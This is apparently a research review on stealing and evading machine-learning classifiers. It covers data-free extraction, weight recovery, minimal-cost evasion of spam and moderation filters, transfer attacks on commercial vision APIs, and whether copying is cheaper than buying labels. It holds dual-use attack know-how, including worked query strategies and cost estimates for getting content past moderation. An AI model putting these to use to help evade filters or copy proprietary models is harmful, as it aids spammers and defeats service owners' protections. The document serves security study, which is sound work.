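More successful attacks train a second network, a generator, to turn noise into useful images. The attacker sends these images to the target, trains the copy to give the same answers, adjusts the generator, and repeats the process. Researchers call this "data-free" stealing. In several of these attacks, the generator learns to produce images for which the copy and the target give different answers. This takes many queries, because the attacker can't look inside the target to see how an image should change and has to alter the image slightly and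 query the target again.

Liu, Wen and colleagues argue that the images need variety most. They measured how evenly the target's predictions were spread over the ten classes, on a scale whose maximum is ln 10, or 2.30. Random noise scored 1.20, and a copy trained on it was right 33% of the time. Photographs of celebrities' faces scored 1.05, and a copy trained on them was right only 18% of the time, so using real images isn't enough. The team then trained a generator solely to increase variety. Its images scored 1.95, and the copy was right 88.5% of the time. The attacker can measure variety on the copy, so adjusting the generator takes no queries.

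This simplified the attack, but the main comparison still used 20 million queries, a common number in this research. With that many queries, three attacks that relied on scores produced copies that agreed with the target on 89.3%, 92.1% and 92.6% of test pictures.

The queries can take far longer than the computing. Liu, Wen and colleagues' attack took an hour on a powerful server, but a service that allowed 10,000 queries a day would take almost five and a half years to answer 20 million queries.

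In their review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues compared the number of queries with the number of examples in the target's training set. Data-free attacks needed more than 100 queries per training example on average. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 20 million queries is 400 per picture, whereas the owner needed only one label for each. An attacker with no data needs more because the information the owner got from the pictures has to come from the target's answers.

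*Attackers Can Do Better* showed in 2025 that attacks with artificial pictures don't need this many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues took their pictures from Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, and ran attacks with 1,000 to 45,000 labels. They also tried choosing the pictures from which the copy could learn most. With 10,000 chosen pictures, or 0.2 per training example, the copy agreed with the target on 78.6% of test pictures, slightly more than with 45,000 unchosen ones. This reduction in queries is much smaller than the one for straight boundaries, and with only 1,000 or 5,000 labels, choosing sometimes made the copy worse.

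This attack is "data-free" only in a loose sense. The attacker has no photographs, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a great many, and the attacker must know roughly what the target classifies to request the right pictures. The attack also seems to have a ceiling, since doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 chosen pictures raised agreement by only 0.2 points. Two older attacks that also used only labels, but made eight million queries, produced copies that were right 84.5% and 87.9% of the time, against 78.5% for the new attack with 45,000. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the extra six to nine points cost about $12,000.

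### Computing the weights

Since 2020, cryptographers have gone back to recovering the weights themselves, treating them much like a secret key. In most networks, a typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes steadily, the network's score therefore changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off. The attacker looks for the points where that rate changes abruptly.

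A single unit shows what a crease gives away. Let

f(a, b) = max(0, 2a − b)

and suppose the attacker, who doesn't know the 2 or the −1, has found the crease at a = 1, b = 2, where f is zero. Raising a by 0.1 gives 0.2, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0, for a total of 0.2. Doing the same with b gives 0 and 0.1, for a total of 0.1. The weight on a is therefore twice the size of the weight on b. Moving a and b up together and then down together gives a total of 0.1. If the weights had the same sign it would have been 0.3, so their signs must differ. The attacker now knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and a further test shows on which side of the crease the unit is active.

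The same measurement works inside a larger network because all the other units behave linearly near a crease, so their contributions cancel when the attacker adds the two changes. After recovering one layer, the attacker can account for its effect and move on to the next. The attack fully succeeds when the copy is functionally equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same scores for every input. Training a copy on the original's answers doesn't achieve this.

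Until recently, these attacks on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) removed that assumption. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so each unit takes input from only a small patch. The weights the attacker recovers for a unit are therefore zero outside its patch. The size of the patch is the size of the grid, and the distance between neighbouring patches is the step by which the grid moves. Patches cut off at the edge show that the network pads its images with zeros. The number of distinct sets of weights is the number of grids in the layer.

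Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw scores and from labels. With raw scores, the complete attack on one network with two convolutional layers took about 1.46 million queries and under three minutes of computing. Around 214,000 of those queries were enough to reveal the architecture, and the attack needed them to recover the weights anyway, so not knowing the architecture adds almost no queries.

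The three approaches compare as follows. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Approach | Queries | Agreement with target | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, labels (Oliynyk and colleagues) | 45,000 | 93.4% | Pictures from the target's own data set |
| Real photographs, scores (Jagielski and colleagues) | 4,000 | 94.0% | The same, plus unlabelled pictures |
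| Real photographs, labels (best unrelated-photograph result below 40,000 queries in Oliynyk and colleagues) | 30,000 | 84.1% | Any large photograph collection |
| Artificial pictures, scores (Liu, Wen and colleagues) | 20 million | 89.3% to 92.6% | No photographs from the target's task |
| Artificial pictures, labels (Oliynyk and colleagues) | 10,000 | 78.6% | An existing image generator and a rough idea of the task |
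| Computing the weights, raw scores (Liu, Ma and colleagues) | 1.46 million | Aims at 100% on all inputs | Very precise scores, free choice of inputs and a small network |

### Which results carry over to large models?

The d + 1 rule holds for any number of features. Copying a linear spam filter with 290,000 features, like those Lowd and Meek simulated, would take 290,001 precise scores, which would cost $435 at $1.50 per 1,000. If the attacker sees only labels, the lower bound is about 3.9 million queries for an ε of 0.0001. It is less clear whether an attacker could get near that figure, because the largest classifier Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested had 64 features, and choosing each query means solving an optimisation problem that grows with the number of features.

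The attack on trees should also work on larger trees, with proportionately more queries. It doesn't carry over directly to forests, which combine the answers of many trees, because a combined score doesn't identify a single leaf.

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how many queries an attacker needs to make an approximate copy. Oliynyk and colleagues trained the same type of copy on 45,000 labels from each of three targets. Agreement between copy and target was 91.7% for a network with 5 million parameters, 93.4% for one with 21 million, and 95.4% for another with 21 million that had been pretrained on a larger image collection. The most accurate target was the easiest to copy. They conclude that the difficulty of the task matters more than the complexity of the target.

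That is mildly bad news for the owners of large models, but all three targets sorted tiny pictures into ten categories. There is little research on harder tasks. Of the 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' review, 45 used CIFAR-10 or one of two even simpler collections, and none attacked the newer architectures that led the CIFAR-10 rankings, such as vision transformers. The review also cites an attempt to imitate ChatGPT by training smaller language models on its answers, which copied its style but were much less reliable on facts. ChatGPT is not a classifier, but this gives some reason to doubt that results from copying small models will hold for large ones.

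The data-free attacks look least likely to scale. If the ratio of 100 queries per training example held for a target trained on a million photographs, copying it would take 100 million queries and cost $150,000 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Larger and more detailed pictures might well raise the ratio. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that such attacks are a practical threat to complex classifiers, and given these numbers they are probably right.

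So far, attacks have computed the weights of only small networks. The most varied network that Liu, Ma and colleagues tested has three convolutional layers and, going by their description, about 800 parameters. A ResNet-34 has roughly 26,000 times as many. The network they tested classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly, which is poor for that task. The attack also relies on changing inputs by tiny amounts, which an ordinary image file, with 256 levels of brightness per colour, may not allow.

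Many deployed models would not allow this many queries. The review cites a survey of practitioners in which the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all. The second most common answer was unlimited access, and some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. With 1,000 queries, an attacker could exactly copy a logistic regression with up to 999 features, but would fall just short of the 1,150 queries it took to copy BigML's 26-leaf credit tree. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the target's labels for 1,000 pictures would agree with the target roughly 66% to 83% of the time, depending on which pictures the attacker sent.

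## How much of the boundary must the copy get right?

In most published attacks, researchers judge a copy by how often it agrees with the target across a whole test set. But a spammer only needs the copy to be right on messages like the ones they want to send.

The two-feature spam filter flags a message when L + E/2 is above 4. In the first example, the advertiser's message had four exclamation marks, and four queries showed that three links were too many and two were acceptable. The advertiser already has a copy of a small part of the filter, because the rule "more than two links is spam" matches the filter on every message with four exclamation marks. The rule is wrong for some other messages, such as one with four links and no exclamation marks, which the rule flags and the filter accepts.

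That error makes no difference to the advertiser, but it would matter to someone who wanted to use the copy as a mail filter, because plenty of legitimate mail has several links and no exclamation marks. But even a replacement filter doesn't need to get the whole boundary right. Hardly anyone sends messages with no links and nine exclamation marks, so misclassifying them would do almost no harm.

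### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek turned the spammer's problem into a formula. Let x* be the message the spammer would most like to send, and let aᵢ be the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Sending a different message x then costs

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + a_d|x_d − x_d*|

The spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it accepts, and looks for the accepted message with the lowest a(x). Lowd and Meek count the problem as solvable if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also define an easier version, in which the spammer needs only an accepted message whose a(x) is at most k times the lowest.

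If the boundary is straight and the features can take any value, the cheapest way to cross it is to change a single feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it. In the toy filter, deleting a link lowers the sum by 1 and deleting an exclamation mark lowers it by 0.5, so if both cost the same, the spammer should delete links. The spammer has to know which feature is best and how far to change it, but needs only a rough idea of the rest.

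Most real spam filters of that period used on/off features, such as whether a word appears. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever change such a filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But if every change counts equally, a search that just keeps shortening its list of changes is guaranteed to find a message with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

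They ran this search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With 23,000 dictionary words, the median run took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half the messages were within 17% of the lowest cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs that could not start (16% on one filter and 28% on the other) because swapping words in the body of the two starting messages didn't change the filter's classification.

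The search takes far fewer queries than copying the whole classifier, mostly because it ignores words the spammer wouldn't use. Learning all 290,000 weights from labels would take at least 3.9 million queries at the precision used earlier. For 1,000 words, the same lower bound is about 13,000 queries, which is roughly what the search took. Lowd and Meek say they designed the search to be easy to analyse, not to save queries.

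### When one region is convex

The gap between evading a filter and copying it is much wider for curved boundaries than for straight ones. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studied classifiers in which either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex region. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A straight boundary has a convex region on both sides, while a detector that accepts everything within some distance of normal behaviour has one only on the accepted side.

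The toy filter shows how convexity saves queries. Take the advertiser's message, with six links and four exclamation marks, and count each link or mark added or deleted as one change. The advertiser tests the four messages that make three changes to a single feature:

- three links and four marks
- nine links and four marks
- six links and one mark
- six links and seven marks

The filter flags all four. On the graph, these messages are the corners of a diamond, and because the flagged region is convex, the filter must flag everything inside the diamond too. Four answers therefore rule out all 24 messages within three changes of the original. With four changes, the corner with two links gets through, so four is the fewest changes that can get a message past the filter.

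With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, and the attacker narrows the range of possible costs in rounds, querying each corner at most once per round. If the range initially spans a factor of 100 and the attacker will accept a cost 10% above the lowest, six rounds are enough. For 64 features, that is at most 768 queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 64. Learning the boundary of a general convex region takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Many boundaries still fit the classifier's answers when the search ends, but the attacker doesn't need to know which one is right, because the same message has close to the lowest cost for all of them.

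The result is less alarming than it may sound, partly because the corner argument works only if the flagged region is convex. If only the accepted region is convex, Nelson and colleagues' method takes on the order of D⁵ queries for D features. With 64 features, that is about a billion queries, ignoring constants, which would cost $1.6 million at $1.50 per 1,000.

The way the attacker measures cost matters as well. Suppose the flagged region is convex, but the attacker wants to minimise the straight-line distance from the original instead of the sum of the changes. Any method then needs at least

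((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case to get within a share ε of the lowest cost. With 64 features, getting within a factor of two takes at least 7,500 queries, and getting within 10% takes about 4 × 10²³.

Proving that a message is nearly the best one that gets past the filter also takes flagged queries, at least one in each of the 2D directions, where D is the number of features. With 64 features, that means at least 128 flagged queries. An attacker who worries about suspension may prefer a worse message without the proof.

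### When neither region is convex

Suppose the operator makes an exception for a newsletter with five links and three exclamation marks. This leaves a hole in the flagged region, two changes away from the advertiser's message. The filter still flags all four corners of the diamond, but that no longer guarantees that it flags every message in between, so the advertiser would have to test those one at a time.

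With two features, that is only 20 more queries. With many features, the search can be hopeless. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that accepts exactly two messages, when the spammer knows only the less useful one. The filter flags every other message, which gives the spammer no hint of where the more useful one is. The spammer can only guess, and with 30 on/off features there are about a billion possibilities.

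Without convexity, attackers have no guarantee of finding a nearly minimal alteration, but they can often still evade the classifier. Neural networks generally have no convex region, and the probing methods that Debenedetti and colleagues measured still found altered images that worked, typically after hundreds or thousands of queries. A much smaller alteration might also have worked, but an attacker with a usable image may not care. For the same reason, a copy that misses the newsletter exception entirely can still be good enough for the advertiser.

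### High agreement with a useless boundary

A copy can agree with its target on nearly all ordinary inputs and still be wrong wherever the attacker uses it. Suppose a copy of the toy filter has the right weights but puts the threshold at 5 instead of 4, and 3% of ordinary mail falls between the two, so the copy agrees with the filter on 97% of mail. The advertiser uses the copy to find the version of the message that passes with the fewest deleted links. That version has three links, and the real filter flags it. The filter flags every advertisement trimmed this way, so the transfer rate is zero, because the search always stops in the narrow band where the copy is wrong.

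Now suppose the copy puts the threshold at 3 and another 3% of mail falls between 3 and 4. Agreement is again 97%, but the transfer rate is 100%, because every advertisement trimmed to pass this copy also passes the real filter. Each has one more link deleted than necessary.

Average agreement between the copy and the original is a sensible measure for someone who wants to replace the service, because it covers the inputs the replacement will receive, and most of those are far from the boundary. An attacker who searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the classifier's decision will end up at the boundary, so they need the copy to be accurate there.

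Copies also tend to match the target least well there. Training pushes a copy towards the right labels on its training inputs, but many different boundaries can separate the same inputs. Jagielski and Papernot point out that even repeating the owner's training on the same data produces a different network. The starting weights are random, the training examples arrive in a random order, and graphics processors don't always do the arithmetic in the same way. In the clothing experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, these differences alone made the copies disagree with the target on about a third of adversarial pictures.

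The attacker can make up for a misplaced boundary in the copy by going past it. With the threshold at 5, deleting one extra link raises the transfer rate from zero to 100%.

### Poor copies that worked

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) succeeded with a rather poor copy, probably partly because they went well past the boundary. MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers, trained the target for them on 50,000 handwritten digits. The target was right 95% of the time and returned only labels. The team started its copy from 150 digits and repeatedly added altered versions of its pictures, labelled by the target. The copy was right 81.2% of the time, so it must have agreed with the target on roughly 76% to 86% of digits. Even so, 84.2% of the digits they altered using the copy fooled the target.

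A second copy started from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of digits correctly, but 78.7% of the altered digits made with it fooled the target.

The alterations were large, changing each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. In a separate test on the team's own target, the transfer rate was 22% when the limit was 25% of the range and 85% when the limit was 50%.

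Papernot and colleagues' results for digits suggest that a copy's accuracy is strongly linked to its transfer rate. They list nine copies with different architectures, whose accuracies range from 69% to 83% and transfer rates from 43% to 76%. The correlation between the two is 0.88, or 0.81 without the copy that shared the target's architecture. They nevertheless conclude that there is no strong link, having found that the least accurate of their three copies of a traffic-sign classifier transferred about as well as the others.

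They also attacked digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them. They used copies made from only 800 queries to alter digits, and 96.2% of the altered digits fooled Amazon's classifier and 88.9% fooled Google's. But the rate depends heavily on the target. It fell to 1.3% against a target that the team had trained on digits altered as much as those in the attack.

### Tests on commercial services

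Recognising digits is an easy task, and the researchers in that study had supplied the targets' training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested services that companies had built for their own customers. They trained classifiers on about 5,000 public photographs in ten categories without using any answers from the services, so these classifiers were stand-ins for the targets rather than copies. They altered the same 200 photographs under 180 combinations of stand-in, training method and attack, and sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to four services. A picture counted as a success if the service no longer gave any label for the original object with reasonable confidence. The researchers had to match labels by hand, because a service may answer "sport" for a picture of baseball.

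| Service | Average success rate | Success rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 25.4% |

For the last column, the team changed every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down at random, until the stand-in made a mistake. This crude method did better than the average of the sophisticated ones on all four services. Across the attacks, the total size of the alteration correlated with success at over 0.8.

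More accurate stand-ins didn't reliably make attacks on the service more successful. Pretraining the stand-ins on a larger image collection raised their accuracy by about five percentage points but lowered the attacks' success rate by about two. However, the share of pictures for which the service made the same mistake as the stand-in rose by about two points. Mao and colleagues doubt that "similarity" between models is a well-defined idea.

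Another task, telling men from women in photographs, had only two classes. Success rates on the three services that offered it averaged between 2.8% and 11.7%, depending on the service and the direction of the mistake. A moderation filter that either passes or blocks a picture also has two classes, so these lower figures may be the better guide to the moderation example.

More recent work adds little about commercial services. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested altered versions of 60 images on Baidu Cloud and reports a success rate at least 5% higher than rival methods. If that means percentage points, the difference could be as few as three images. Laboratory rates vary widely. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on well-defended classifiers, lists rates from 0.9% to 18.5% for ten methods that used standard networks as stand-ins for the target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks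 in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) warns that most tests of transfer use pairs of models with overlapping training data. Real attackers seldom have the target's data, so published rates are probably too high.

### What the transfer rate does to the break-even count

In the moderation example, probing takes 1,750 queries per useful image. The break-even count depends on whether further candidates for a photograph can work after the first has failed.

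| Transfer rate | Break-even count if later candidates have the same chance | Break-even count if later candidates never work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 219 | 439 |
| 0.05 | 222 | 4,432 |
| 0.001 | 511 | 511,111 |

A fall in the success rate from 0.5 to 0.05 hardly matters if every candidate has the same chance of working, but it multiplies the break-even count by ten if later candidates never work. Under the second assumption, at a rate of 0.001, the attacker would need to want half a million images and spend $1.3 million by either route before copying became cheaper. Below a rate of about 0.0006, or one in 1,750, copying is never cheaper under either assumption.

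A low success rate also uses up accounts. At a rate of 0.001, an attacker using the copy sends 999 failures for every success. Probing takes 1,750 queries per success, and at least 875 of them are flagged. An attacker who mainly fears suspension might therefore gain nothing from the copy, even where it saves fees.

At the average transfer rates in Mao and colleagues' main test, 6.4% to 23.2%, the break-even count would be between about 950 and 3,450 if later candidates never work. However, their stand-ins needed no answers from the target, so an attacker using one could save the $75 that harvesting costs in the example. If the other expenses are the same, a small increase in the transfer rate, such as from 7.1% to 8.2%, would make harvesting worth the money.

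### Local and global copies

An attacker can also save money by copying only the boundary around one kind of input, such as variations on a single product's advertisements. This saves nothing if the filter has a straight boundary, because an exact copy of any stretch determines the rest. If the boundary is curved, the attacker has to learn each stretch separately, so copying one stretch can cost much less than copying the whole boundary.

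Assume that a local copy for the moderation example takes 5,000 queries and $100 of other expenses, for a total cost of $107.50. With the same transfer rate of 0.3 and the same chance for each candidate, it breaks even at 41 useful images, compared with 220 for the global copy. All 41 have to come from the region the local copy covers.

At $575, the global copy costs more than five local copies but less than six, so local copies are cheaper only for an attacker whose images fall into five regions or fewer. If $80 of the $100 is for software that the attacker can reuse, each additional local copy costs $27.50, and the two approaches cost the same at 18 regions. Local copies also require the attacker to know the regions in advance, whereas a global copy may cover images that the attacker didn't anticipate.

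A local copy might have a higher transfer rate, because its labels come from the part of the boundary that the attacker will use. For the same reason, it is harder to build without being noticed. If half of the 5,000 queries used to build it fall on the wrong side of the boundary, the target flags 2,500 of them, about as many as in three direct searches. An attacker building a global copy can rely much more on innocent images, particularly if the target returns scores.

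## When is copying cheaper than training a classifier of one's own?

Someone who wants a classifier to use, rather than a way to evade someone else's, can collect examples, pay for labels and train a model instead of copying the target. Shafran and colleagues compare the two options by adding up the cost of examples and labels for each.

Suppose an honest builder needs N examples, and each costs d to collect and l to label. A thief sends Q queries at c each, and each input costs d′ to obtain. Theft is cheaper if

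Q(c + d′) < N(d + l)

The formula omits the cost of training, because both sides have to train a model.

### Reworking the CIFAR-10 case

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, including the test set. Anyone can collect pictures of frogs and trucks from the web for almost nothing, so someone who trains their own classifier pays only for labels. At four cents per picture, the labels cost $2,400.

Shafran and colleagues set two attacks against this figure. One sends 20 million artificial images, which also cost nothing to collect, so it saves money only if a query costs less than

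$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012

The other sends 3,000 pictures from the target's own data set and breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000, or $0.80 per query.

This calculation contains an error. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling would cost $2,000 from Google and $2,400 from Amazon, but then use $2,400 for a builder who buys from Google. Using Google's own figure lowers the two thresholds to $0.0001 and $0.67. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the error would have determined whether copying was cheaper, because 20 million queries would have cost $2,000, which is $400 less than Amazon's labels but the same as Google's. At today's prices the error makes no difference. The $1.50 per 1,000 in the moderation example is more than 12 times the per-prediction threshold based on $2,400, and even AWS's rate for its largest customers, $0.25 per 1,000, is about twice that threshold.

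The four-cent label is also uncertain. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists the amounts a customer can offer each worker for classifying an image, which start at 1.2 cents and don't include four cents. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* adds a fee for each image and recommends using several workers per image. At the minimum rate and before the fee, 60,000 labels cost $720 with one worker per image, $2,160 with three and $3,600 with five. *CrowdAgent* (2025) uses a price of 1.5 cents for simple items on a platform run by NetEase, at which 60,000 labels cost $900. Across this range, the threshold for the 20-million-query attack stays below $0.0002 per query. The attack therefore still costs more than buying labels at both of the current prices above, though at Amazon's 2016 price it would have cost less than the more expensive labels.

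A more serious problem with the $0.80 threshold is that 3,000 pictures aren't enough to train a copy as accurate as the target. In Shafran and colleagues' own tests, a copy trained on the target's answers to 10% of its training pictures was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the target. With half the training pictures, the copy reached 92.1%. They found 5% sufficient only on easier tasks, such as reading house numbers.

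Better training methods narrow this gap. Oliynyk and colleagues started from a pretrained network and reached about 89% accuracy with 5,000 labels, and Jagielski's team, which also used unlabelled pictures, reached 93.3% with 4,000 answers. But an honest builder can use the same methods. If 3,000 labelled pictures are enough for the thief, they should also be enough for the builder, who would then pay $120 for labels instead of $2,400. The thief's true break-even price is therefore four cents per query, and theft can save at most $120. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, theft saves $115.50.

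This correction assumes that the target's answers teach a copy no more than ordinary labels would.

### Does the target teach more than the labels?

Shafran and colleagues tested that assumption by training copies on the same pictures with three kinds of answers: the target's scores, the target's labels, and the true labels that came with the data set. The three copies were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, so the thief saved no computing time. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target was merely a "labeling oracle", a service that labels pictures.

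Scores helped attackers who had few real pictures. In one test, the attacker had 1% of the target's training pictures and used random noise for the rest of its 50,000 queries. The copy was right 26.4% of the time when the target returned labels and 47.2% when it returned scores. With 10% of the training pictures, scores raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 82.6%.

One copy made by Oliynyk and colleagues, trained on 45,000 of the target's labels, was right 96.7% of the time, while the target was right 93.6% of the time. Some of the copy's accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the target. The copy had started from a network pretrained on a larger image collection, and the target hadn't.

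### Why the thief needs realistic data

An attacker without the target's kind of data can still learn something by sending other pictures. When Shafran and colleagues replaced the random noise in the 1% test with photographs of house numbers, accuracy with scores rose from 47.2% to 75.3%. An attacker who already had half the training pictures gained almost nothing from extra queries of any kind.

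The paper's main experiment tests what happens when a classifier's answers on unfamiliar inputs no longer show how it treats real ones. The paper illustrates this with a straight boundary on a graph where all real inputs lie between 20 and 80 on the horizontal axis. If the boundary is the same straight line everywhere, two queries anywhere on the axis are enough to find its slope. If the owner replaces the line with a different one below 20 and another above 80, ordinary users notice nothing, but an attacker who doesn't know where the real inputs lie must find five numbers, which takes at least six queries. A second false line on each side raises this to nine numbers and at least ten queries.

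One defence made a classifier check its own confidence on every query. If its highest score was above a threshold, it returned the genuine answer. Otherwise, it returned a false one. To choose the false answer, a separate network found which cluster of training pictures the query most resembled. Each cluster had a fixed wrong class, and the classifier returned scores typical of that class. The false answers therefore looked genuine, and similar queries tended to get the same wrong class, so an attacker couldn't easily spot them by their inconsistency.

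The copies' accuracy then fell towards that of copies made without the extra queries, and sometimes below it, because the copies had learned some of the false answers. The effect was weaker for a text classifier. Sentences from Wikipedia, and even random strings of real words, share much of their vocabulary with ordinary text, so the classifier classified them with high confidence and returned genuine answers.

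Shafran and colleagues infer that a thief needs either realistic data or a very large number of queries. Their experiment supports this only for targets whose answers on unfamiliar inputs are uninformative, and they had to alter the target to make it behave that way. The alteration reduced its accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 95.5% to 84.1% with the threshold at 0.90, and to 60.4% at 0.95. They describe the altered classifier as a measuring tool and don't propose it as a defence. On an unaltered target, unfamiliar pictures remain useful to a thief who has few real ones.

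### How often does a random input look real?

The same paper estimates that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of landing in the region of real data for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and a 0.01% chance for a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. If one random image in ten million is useful, finding 3,000 of them takes 30 billion queries and costs $45 million at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

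These estimates are much less reliable than they look, because they rest on the target's confidence, which is a poor guide to whether an input resembles real data. Shafran and colleagues counted a random input as realistic if the target was more than 90% confident about it, after halving the target's raw outputs to lower its confidence. Without the halving, the figures are 59% and 45%, and the attacker would need only about 5,100 random images to find 3,000 "realistic" ones. That can't be right, since random noise almost never looks like a photograph. The adjusted test also rejects 15.9% of genuine test pictures.

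The noise attack described earlier provides better evidence. Its copy matched the target's output on only 31% of test pictures after 20 million queries.

Image generators have also made the choice between realistic data and millions of queries less stark. With 10,000 well-chosen generated pictures, Oliynyk and colleagues made copies that were right 75% to 79% of the time, using queries that would cost $15. But generated pictures also help people who train their own classifier. Someone who asks a generator for a frog already has a label for the picture and doesn't need to buy one from the target or anybody else, though that label, like the target's, will sometimes be wrong.

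### What labels cost now

A thief who copies a classifier uses it as a labelling service, which may be cheaper than paying people for labels. At $1.50 per 1,000 answers, labelling 50,000 pictures would cost the thief $75, compared with $2,000 for Amazon's human labels at four cents each.

General-purpose language models have removed much of copying's cost advantage. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and machine labels for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, a task close to commercial moderation. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. The team trained four types of small classifier on each set. With 3,800 labels from either source, the results were similar. Three of the four types did better with about 25,000 machine labels, which cost $28, than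 with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, while the fourth did better with the human labels.

The price of machine labels varies enormously, depending mostly on the model and how much text it processes for each label. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports that 1,000 labels cost less than three cents with DeepSeek-V3, which processed about 88 tokens (word fragments) per label, and 65 cents with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a single label from GPT-5.2 Pro costs 36 cents, allowing 10,000 tokens for each. That approaches the £0.41 its authors paid for three crowd workers to label one example. For pictures, *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) gives a 2024 price of $0.25 per 1,000 with Google's Gemini Flash.

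| Labeller and material | Source | Price per 1,000 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, opinions in text | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | $360 | $18,000 |
| Crowd workers, comments | Hakimi and colleagues | $83 | $4,150 |
| Crowd workers, photographs | Shafran and colleagues | $40 | $2,000 |
| Crowd workers, simple items | *CrowdAgent* | $15 | $750 |
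| The target, photographs | Moderation example | $1.50 | $75 |
| GPT-5.2, comments | Hakimi and colleagues | $1.08 | $54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, short texts | *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* | $0.65 | $33 |
| Gemini Flash, photographs | Al-Hamadani | $0.25 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3, short texts | *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* | $0.03 | $1.36 |

The rows cover different tasks, so they give only orders of magnitude, but four of the five machine labellers are cheaper than the target. A thief who queries a free service pays even less, but saves at most what an honest builder would have spent, which for many tasks is now under $100. An hour of the thief's time could easily cost more than the saving.

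Cheap machine labels are useful only if they are accurate enough, and on some tasks machines now match or beat ordinary annotators. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, a specific person or nobody in particular. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators, though the best single annotator reached 95.7%.

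Machine labels for images are less dependable. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used freely available models to find and name the objects in four image collections. The computing cost $1.18, while human labels would have cost an estimated $124,092 at Amazon's lowest price. The labels were scored on a combined measure of missed and mistaken objects, where 1 is perfect. The best machine labels scored 0.785 for a collection with 20 everyday categories but only 0.215 for one with 1,203 categories, many of them rare. A builder whose categories are unusual may still need people to label the images.

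A third choice is to use a cheap general model directly and own no classifier. Al-Hamadani calculates that a detector for 100 kinds of object, trained on human labels, costs more than paying Gemini per image until it has processed about 55 million images. The detector was more accurate, at 91.2% against Gemini's 68.5% on everyday objects, so the cheaper choice isn't always good enough. But someone who only wants to avoid a moderation service's fees should probably price a general model before trying to copy the service's classifier.

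### When honest labels are expensive or unavailable

Copying can become cheaper when the labels must come from experts. Al-Hamadani cites rates of $150 to $300 an hour for radiologists, compared with $15 to $30 for crowd workers, and a price of $1 or more for each object marked in a medical image. At $1 per label, 60,000 labels cost $60,000, and the break-even price for an attack with 20 million queries rises to $0.003 per query. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack would cost $30,000, half as much as the labels. It saves money once a label costs more than 50 cents, provided that the copy is good enough and the service answers all 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues also make an exception for medical data.

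Some labels can't be bought from annotators. Someone who looks at a card payment usually can't tell whether it was fraudulent, and the bank finds out later, when the customer complains. If a newcomer wants 3,000 confirmed frauds to train on and loses $100 to each, the labels cost it $300,000. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, three million payments would include about 3,000 frauds, and a thief could instead have an established fraud classifier label them all for $4,500, at $1.50 per 1,000. The thief would get the classifier's guesses rather than confirmed outcomes, but the classifier learned from losses that somebody else bore. The thief would still need three million realistic payment records, which may be as hard to get as the labels.

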